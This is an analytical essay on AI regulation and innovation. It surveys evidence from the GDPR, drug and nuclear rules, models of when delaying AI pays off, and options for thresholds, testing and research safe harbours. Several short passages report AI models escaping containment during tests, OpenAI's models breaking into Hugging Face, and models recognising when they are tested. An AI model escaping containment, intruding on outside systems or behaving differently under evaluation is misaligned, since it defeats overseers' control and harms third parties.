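The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The true share for regulation could plausibly lie anywhere between −4.0% and 9.7%, and even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the gap.

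The method limits what this result can show about AI in two ways. It measures strictness with an OECD index of general product-market rules, such as licences that keep new companies out of an industry, so even the strictest AI law in the world might hardly change a country's score. It also treats the other five factors as separate from regulation. If strict rules had kept technology companies from growing in Europe, the calculation would attribute the damage to "fewer high-tech industries" rather than to regulation. The result still weakens the popular claim that regulation in general explains Europe's lag, but it doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act.

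The paper tests the Act's effect more directly by counting patents for core AI methods. Filings from the EU were 97.9% higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, while American filings were 78.6% higher. But the European Commission only proposed the Act in 2021, and no company had to obey it until 2025. The EU was also paying for AI research and chip factories. Tomić and Dragičević found that spending and regulation rose so closely together that they couldn't separate their effects.

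Medical AI should be sensitive to the EU AI Act, since it faces both medical and AI rules. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act's announcement, over six years. It found no lasting, statistically significant change, except that the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed in one set of OECD figures. Again, this tests the effect of an announcement. Clinical Trials Arena reported in 2025 that device makers wouldn't need outside checks under the Act until August 2027, and the digital omnibus later added a year. Companies may have seen no reason to change their plans so far ahead.

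Surveys can reveal effects that don't show up in patents, such as a company quietly dropping a feature. In a survey described by Jones (2025) in the Semafor article *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply.

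The survey comes from The App Association, a trade group that campaigns against strict technology rules. Jones doesn't say who paid for it. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple, which has fought several EU digital laws, provided more than half of the association's funding. Companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to blame regulation for their delays. Even at face value, the share of companies reporting delays differed by only about 16 points between the two continents, because many American companies reported them too, despite having no federal AI law. Most of the AI Act's requirements had not taken effect when the results appeared in October 2025, so European respondents were probably thinking partly of the GDPR.

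There is also weak evidence that the Act discouraged people from founding companies. A student thesis on more than 55,000 AI start-ups found that fewer new ones appeared in the EU, relative to the United States, after the Commission's proposal in April 2021. But its data end in 2023, before the Act became law, and the American boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have produced the same pattern.

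### Rules that prompt innovation

Some economists think regulation can increase innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde made the best-known argument for this in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They pointed out that pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to pollute less may discover a cheaper way to work. This idea, the Porter hypothesis, puzzled other economists, because a company that wants profits shouldn't need a regulator to tell it where to find them. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers overlook many opportunities because they have limited time and information.

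Researchers now test three versions of the hypothesis:

- In the weak version, regulation makes companies innovate in order to comply.
- In the narrow version, flexible rules that set a goal prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.
- In the strong version, the innovation saves companies more than the rule costs them.

Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues tested three versions of the Porter hypothesis in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2011), using survey answers from about 4,200 industrial sites in seven countries. They found strong support for the weak version, that environmental regulation prompts innovation, and qualified support for the narrow version, that flexible regulation prompts more innovation than prescriptive rules do. They found no support for the strong version, that the innovation more than makes up for the cost of complying. Tomić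 and Dragičević read the wider literature similarly. Regulation can change what companies invent, but companies shouldn't expect to profit from it overall.

The EU's carbon market, which makes large polluters pay for their emissions, provides a cleaner test because it covers only installations above a certain size. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. The regulated companies filed up to 10% more patents for low-carbon technology, without cutting back on other inventions.

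Privacy law seems to have had a similar effect on companies that help others comply. The *Academic report* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that investment in European start-ups fell by 36% after the GDPR, but investment in those focused on privacy and security rose by 50%.

Patents for privacy technology give a less clear answer:

| Growth in privacy patents after the GDPR | EU | United States |
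|---|---|---|
| All patents | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Patents that passed a quality filter | 70.9% | 44.2% |

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the law discouraged trivial patents and encouraged good ones. Their filter keeps patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. A joint filing by a French and a German company therefore passes, but one by a Californian and a Texan company doesn't. If cross-border teamwork within Europe was growing for other reasons, the filter would make European inventions seem to improve faster than they did.

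These patents also cover computer security and encryption, which a privacy law makes more valuable, so they can rise while the number of new apps falls. AI rules could similarly increase research into monitoring models or containing them during tests while slowing the development of new abilities. People who worry most about superintelligence would count that as a success, but a company waiting for a better model might not.

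### Medicines

Drug regulation has a much longer record than privacy law and more closely resembles licensing. A 1962 law required American drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked and to wait for approval before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed the drugs it had approved under the older law. By 1984 it had considered 3,443 products and judged 1,051 ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had presumably taken them in place of a treatment that worked.

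The 1962 US law requiring proof that new drugs work seems to have kept some useful drugs off the market. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), compared the years before and after the law and found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. By his estimate, patients lost far more by going without useful new drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. But companies might have introduced fewer drugs anyway, because they had already made the easiest discoveries and thalidomide had made people wary of new drugs.

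*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, compared drug research in the United States with drug research in Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If both countries shared the causes of the threefold fall, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of drug research. The effect could be larger, since Britain also tightened its controls in that decade.

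Even worthwhile safety reviews can also shorten lives if they are too slow. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law on user fees gave patients between 140,000 and 310,000 more years of life by getting drugs to them sooner. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe took away at most about 56,000 years.

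### Nuclear power

Safety rules have prevented harm from nuclear accidents. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated in 1979, about half of its core melted. The thick containment building that American rules required kept almost all of the radioactive material inside, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building. About 30 people died within months, and an international group of experts expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. The two reactors differed in other ways, so containment doesn't explain the whole difference in harm.

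American reactors also became far more expensive to build during these years. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), traced over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Critics of regulation can fairly reply that some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy inspectors, and that rule changes during construction left expensive crews waiting or redoing their work.

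Building fewer reactors meant burning more coal and gas, which also kills people. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. A rule that made reactors a little safer but kept many from being built could therefore have caused more deaths than it prevented. It is hard to say how many the rules stopped. American utilities had almost quit ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

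### A few very large developers

Frontier developers have little in common with most of the companies in these studies. Compliance costs that could force a small app off the market are tiny compared with their training budgets. The French threshold discourages innovation by companies that are about to cross it, but the largest AI developers passed California's $500 million revenue threshold long ago. Innovation might dip in a similar way among smaller developers if some kept a training run just below 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid new duties. The small effect on the most-cited French patents is mildly reassuring about frontier research, though inventions by companies with fewer than 100 employees are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would do.

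The studies apply better to companies that might become frontier developers. Anthropic was a start-up in 2021 and needed outside investors. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, raised its early money in 2023, largely from American investors, even though the EU was then negotiating the AI Act. But Mistral is only one success, and it doesn't refute an average fall of a fifth in a certain type of deal. If investors are as bad at predicting the next Mistral as app developers are at predicting a hit, Europe could miss out on an important company because slightly fewer start-ups were funded, and no one would notice.

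The effect also depends on what a rule requires. The French labour rules and the GDPR require committees, consent and records, so evidence about them is most relevant to laws such as SB 53 that mainly require documents. Nobody has measured the effect of a limit on training compute or a ban on automated research. Such limits would slow research on purpose, by an amount that would depend mostly on where legislators set them. Drug regulation is a better guide to rules that make developers wait for approval, and its effect was large. But a drug trial can take years because diseases develop slowly, whereas an evaluator can run thousands of tests on a model in a few weeks.

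Better evidence on frontier developers will be hard to get because there are too few of them for statistics to separate a law's effect from chance. The large American developers nearly all sell in Europe and fall under California's law, so they can't serve as an unregulated comparison group. Chinese developers are a poor comparison too, because they face China's own rules and American limits on the chips they can buy.

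Researchers can at least check when products reach each market. Tomić and Dragičević note that Meta and Apple both blamed EU rules when they held back AI products from Europe in 2024. Europeans had to wait, but that doesn't show that research in California slowed down. More than a year after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, METR's measurements for November 2026 showed some abilities growing exponentially. The rules in force so far clearly haven't stopped frontier research, but researchers can't tell from these measurements whether it would have gone slightly faster without the rules.

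## When is slower progress worth its cost?

To judge whether a rule is excessive, legislators have to weigh the benefits lost because of it against the harm it prevents. A study showing that a rule had slowed AI research by a tenth wouldn't be enough to show that the rule was excessive. Speed limits make people arrive later, but countries keep them because they prevent deaths.

### The break-even test

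For rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, the simplest test is this:

- Delay pays if (fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss from a catastrophe) > benefits forgone.

If a year's delay does society 1 unit of harm, because better medicines and higher incomes arrive a year later, and a catastrophe would do 100 units, the delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Cutting the probability from 10% to 8.5% would justify the delay because it would prevent 1.5 units of harm on average, but cutting it to 9.5% would prevent only half a unit. A high risk isn't enough to justify a delay. If the risk is 30% and will still be 30% next year, waiting a year achieves nothing, although society might decide never to go ahead.

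Time doesn't make AI safer unless somebody uses it to do safety research. Suppose researchers remove 15% of the remaining risk each year:

| Year of delay | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Expected loss avoided | Benefits forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 8.5% | 1.5 units | 1 unit |
| Second | 8.5% | 7.2% | 1.3 units | 1 unit |
| Third | 7.2% | 6.1% | 1.1 units | 1 unit |
| Fourth | 6.1% | 5.2% | 0.9 units | 1 unit |

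With these numbers, society should wait three years and then go ahead. If the rule also halved the speed of safety research, for instance by keeping researchers away from the newest models, the first year would remove only 0.75 points of risk and even a one-year delay would fail the test. If safety research stopped, every year of delay would be a pure loss.

The costs and benefits of delay can be roughly compared in dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. A delay that cost every American $5,000 would therefore break even if it lowered their risk of death by 0.05 percentage points. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic,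 when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But this calculation leaves out any lives that AI would save, and including them can change the answer completely.

### Harm that can't be undone

A society can also let a technology in gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use an economic model to show when that is best. It makes four main assumptions:

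- A new technology can replace an old one in every sector of the economy, and it improves faster than the old one.
- Nobody knows whether it will lead to a disaster. In the paper's main example, the probability is 20% at first, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average.
- After a disaster, each sector that uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to give it up. The damage ranges from one to five times what the technology produces there.
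- The better the technology, the more damage it does.

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. After 20 years without one, the probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being stuck, times the value of everything lost from then on.

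Suppose the damage in one sector would be three times output, and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year while the old one improves by 2%. After 20 years the new technology would produce 13% more, but the expected loss would still equal about 44% of the old technology's output. The gain exceeds the expected loss only after about 35 years. Less dangerous sectors switch earlier and more dangerous ones later, so full adoption takes about 40 years.

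If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The wait is longer because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so losing a few early years matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, however, a faster-growing technology should spread faster. Private companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, much as each developer in Gan's racing model ignores most of the harm it risks.

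Acemoglu and Lensman model the use of a technology rather than research on it. In their model, the technology improves at the same speed however few sectors use it, so their result supports delaying dangerous uses of AI more than it supports limiting training. Delaying those uses would not help with a model that escaped during a test, as several did in 2026.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anybody adopts the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn little during a long wait. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to reveal harms while they can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn more from early use, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. They also warn that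 nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs. The 20%, for example, is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman's example can't represent an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, because the model breaks down if growth exceeds its 4% discount rate. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers that case. In its example, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

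Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a 10% gain in consumption would justify the risk. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so society should never take it. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

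As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them than more goods. In the version with a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how people value extra consumption:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should use the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.
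- If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years. People are 57% richer, and the total risk is about 4%.

Jones then considers a one-time gamble, in which the whole risk comes when society first adopts the AI. The table gives the highest probability of extinction worth accepting. The first column shows γ (gamma), and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

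| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of dying, because satisfaction has a ceiling and well-off people are already fairly near it. Longer life justifies much more risk, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. The last column assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

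The model implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, somebody with the average American's consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%. Somebody with half the average would accept up to 4%, and somebody with twice the average only about 0.8%.

These cutoffs are a poor guide to whether to delay AI because they compare adopting it now with never adopting it. A society that declines the gamble in the last column gives up the longer lives forever. Jones notes that society might do better to wait until research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*, and after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was best for some of the values tested. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.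 Many people think extinction is worse than that, and accounting for this view would lower the cutoffs.

### The people who die while waiting

The best-known recent argument against long delays is also based on longer life. It comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts the deaths a delay would fail to prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

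Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

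The choice is less stark if society can wait for a safer launch. In the model, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting (one in 40) and so miss the launch. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 points. It also costs 2.5% of people an 80% chance of a very long life, which is equivalent to 2 points. The two sides are almost equal, so the best delay is only about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other combinations, including these:

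| Risk removed each year | 5% risk at first | 20% risk at first | 50% risk at first | 80% risk at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The top row follows from the break-even test, since waiting can't help if the risk never falls. The longest delays come when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress.

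The model's results change if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. In the model, it is then best never to launch a system with a 50% risk that research can't reduce. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. One version of the model assumes that researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and speeding up the AI research that comes before it can be worthwhile. Bostrom summarizes this advice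 as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a limit on training today would delay AI research too early, and the right time for a delay is when a finished system is ready to deploy.

Bostrom assumes that a late pause would bring a burst of safety progress, but researchers may learn less than he hopes from a system that can recognise when it is being tested. A late pause is also hard to carry out because it comes just when developers expect the largest profit from going ahead. Bostrom estimates the leading developer's head start at a few months, so that developer couldn't pause alone for long without being overtaken.

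The model also overstates the harm of short delays. If 2.5% of people died each year, about 200 million would die in the first year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Many people alive today are young and unlikely to die during a delay of a few years. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the best delay in the example above would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure lies between the two, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged.

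Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later pause when they needed one. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterward. A temporary halt might also become permanent if each generation of leaders found a reason to wait a little longer.

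### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom considers only people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this startling, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today. If future people count, the loss from extinction is far greater. If the loss in the break-even example were 10,000 units instead of 100, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 0.01 percentage points.

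A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of a more complicated moral view and would not endorse that part alone. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, but that doesn't show that governments would be right to risk extinction.

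Living people also want more than long and healthy lives. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for ageing parents, which favours haste, roughly cancels out concern for children, which favours waiting. But he conceded that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

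Surgery, in the same comparison, also requires consent. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even to save the patient's life. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. People who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, and Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. But a delay leaves them with the risks they already had, while a launch would impose a new risk of death on people who might have refused it. In most moral traditions, imposing a danger requires more justification than failing to remove one.

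Fewer people would also die during a delay if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. People would then face no more risk of death while waiting 50 years for a safer launch than they now face while waiting less than ten. If ordinary AI can help find such treatments, a rule that slows only the most dangerous systems gives up much less than one that slows all AI.

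### Why the answers differ so much

The table starts from the example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's example, unchanged | 8 months |
| The risk starts at 5% | None |
| The risk starts at 50% | 9 years |
| Safety research makes no progress | None |
| Only humanity's long-term survival counts | About 29 years |

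The last row applies a rule from Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Even people who care only about humanity's survival shouldn't delay AGI forever, because a war or an engineered disease might end humanity first. They should wait until another year of delay would add more risk from such threats than it would remove from the launch. If those threats had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the wait would be about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI would have fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

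Concern for future people can favour taking more risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. This result again assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could have the same long lives after a few decades of safety research, future generations would lose little from the delay.

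How much future people matter is for voters and legislators to decide, because experiments can't settle it. Experts still disagree widely about the size of the risk, though evidence could in principle resolve that disagreement.

Lawmakers have the most influence over whether a delay makes AI safer. If foreign developers carried on, a national delay might lower the worldwide risk by only a third as much as a delay shared by all countries. In the first year of the break-even example, the saving would then fall from 1.5 units to 0.5, and the delay would no longer be worth its cost. A law could require developers to keep using a set share of their computing power for safety research during the delay. Otherwise, a developer that couldn't release its model might save money by cutting that research first.

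## How can rules protect people at the least cost to innovation?

Once legislators decide that a danger justifies a rule, they must still decide whom it covers, what it requires, how it treats research and how officials can correct it. These choices can raise or lower the rule's cost several-fold without changing its purpose.

### Whom to cover

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that compute thresholds are easy to check and spare small developers. But training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. The table compares four models using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score combines many benchmarks, and a higher score means a more capable model.

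| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148 |

GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while Kimi K2.5, a far more capable Chinese model, is below it. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 to reach about the same score, although Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. All four models are now well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026.

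Researchers disagree about how fast better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models that match abilities others have already reached. At the 60-fold rate, a tenfold reduction would take seven months instead of about two years, and few legislatures could update a compute threshold that often.

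Developers also add a great deal of ability after the main training run. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that with repeated attempts or longer reasoning, a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might reach an ability that would normally take 10²⁶.

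California's compute threshold counts later fine-tuning, but a model's total compute needn't rise in proportion to its danger. In 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's score on a test of attacks against hardened software rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk.

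A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model that can help somebody make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after a better one appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Unless the threshold covers models some way behind the leaders, models outside the law could soon have the same dangerous abilities.

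*Frontier AI Auditing* counts any general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best. One awkward result is that the definition could cover models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before on benchmarks, although they may lag further behind in real use.

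Capability thresholds address the danger most directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that their main drawback is that they give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one triggers new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. Spending is as easy to check as revenue, and the rule would cover risks not tied to a single model, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee. But it would not cover a company that came close to the frontier on a smaller budget, even if that company published its model's weights for anyone to download.

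*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes another option, counting a model's commercial users. This would identify systems that much of the economy depends on, but only after their release.

Each measure fails in a different way, so combining them should work better than using any one alone. A company's spending could trigger duties about security and internal use, while compute could determine which models take a quick test for dangerous abilities, regardless of who made them. Ansari also considers compute useful as a "pre-screen" but inadequate on its own. The quick test would also make mistakes, and these can be surprisingly common.

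### When most of the flagged models are harmless

Suppose 1,000 models take a test and 10 of them are dangerous. The test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Of the roughly 59 flagged models, 85% are harmless, because harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones. A rule that kept every flagged model off the market would block five or six harmless models for each dangerous one.

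A cheap second test can remove most false alarms before anyone pays for a full review. Suppose the second test costs $50,000 per model and a full review costs $2 million. The table compares two settings for the second test. The strict setting requires strong evidence of danger, so it confirms the alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and only 5% of the harmless ones. The cautious setting confirms it for 99% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. The figures are averages.

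| | No second test | Strict second test | Cautious second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models sent to full review | 9 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Harmless models sent to full review | 49.5 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Share of reviewed models that are harmless | 85% | 23% | 53% |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Cost of second tests and full reviews | $117 million | $24 million | $41 million |

The cautious test has more false alarms than the strict one but is probably the better choice. It catches 0.8 additional dangerous models and costs about $16 million more, or about $20 million per additional model caught. This is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than $20 million of harm on average.

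The calculation assumes that the second test makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both tests used the same kind of questions about chemistry, a harmless tutoring model that failed one would probably fail the other. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as whether the model can carry out a dangerous task rather than only describe it. The second test also cannot catch the dangerous model that passed the first, so the regulator must make the first test sensitive even if that creates more false alarms.

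### What the rule demands

Once a rule covers a developer, it can specify a method, a result, or a condition that brings a duty into force. A rule about hacking tests could take any of these forms:

- Detailed rule: computers used for hacking tests must have no internet connection.
- Outcome standard: no model under test may enter an outsider's system.
- If-then duty: if a model can break into a company network unaided, its developer may test it only in a facility from which outside experts have tried and failed to escape.

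With detailed rules, developers know exactly when they have complied, which helps small companies without a safety department. But Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that prescriptive rules for a new technology can lock early assumptions into law. For example, a ban on internet connections would prevent some useful tests of how agents behave online, and it would do nothing about a model that escaped through a customer's network.

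Outcome standards let developers choose the cheapest method that works, and studies of environmental rules suggest that this flexibility encourages innovation. But officials may learn that a method was inadequate only when it fails, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. As a compromise, the regulator can publish one method it will accept and let developers use another if they prove it is at least as safe. Small companies can then follow the published method.

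Many existing rules require a process for managing risk. Reed and colleagues find four common stages in the regulation of online content, personal data, finance and AI: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and correct them. The process adapts to new products without a new law, but it starts by predicting risks, and autonomous agents often do things that nobody predicted.

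If-then duties place little burden on developers until a dangerous ability appears. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already write their own safety frameworks in this form, with stronger security and deployment controls once a model reaches a specified level. People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can support the same duty, because those who expect it to take decades also expect the duty to place no burden on developers for decades.

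The duty is only as effective as the test that triggers it. To stop developers from avoiding the test, a law could set a testing schedule and treat an untested model as if it had the dangerous ability. The law also has to trigger the duty early enough to leave time to prepare. If the necessary security takes a year to build and time horizons double every four months, they will grow eightfold in that year. To have protections ready when models reach a 40-hour horizon, the law would therefore have to require the work to start at about 5 hours.

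Voluntary safety commitments have a poor record. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own in the past two years. A legal duty would prevent a company from quietly raising the level at which its promises take effect.

### Leaving room for research

The simplest way to protect research is to exempt it, but legislators have to decide where research ends. The EU's AI Act may withdraw its exemption when a university publishes a model, yet still exempt a company's riskiest private tests. An exemption based on danger would make more sense. It could free researchers from paperwork when they share a weak model, but still require containment when anyone, including a university, tests a model that can attack real systems.

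A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But an AI company can still sue a researcher who gets past its safeguards, or close the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers promise not to take either step against researchers who test their models in good faith.

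A law that protected all "good-faith safety testing" might have protected OpenAI when its models broke into Hugging Face, because the company was testing them. A better law would cover tests of a developer's own product, require testers to report serious flaws promptly and give the developer time to repair them, and offer no protection for damage to outsiders.

Some proposals also offer developers a safe harbour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by a private body in return for protection from tort lawsuits. This would make their legal risk more predictable, but people harmed by a certified model could lose their compensation, and developers would have less reason to take precautions that certification doesn't require.

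Regulatory sandboxes let companies try new products under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one to financial technology companies in 2016. Each company gets a case officer who explains the rules and helps it apply for authorisation. The company then tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months and submits a report.

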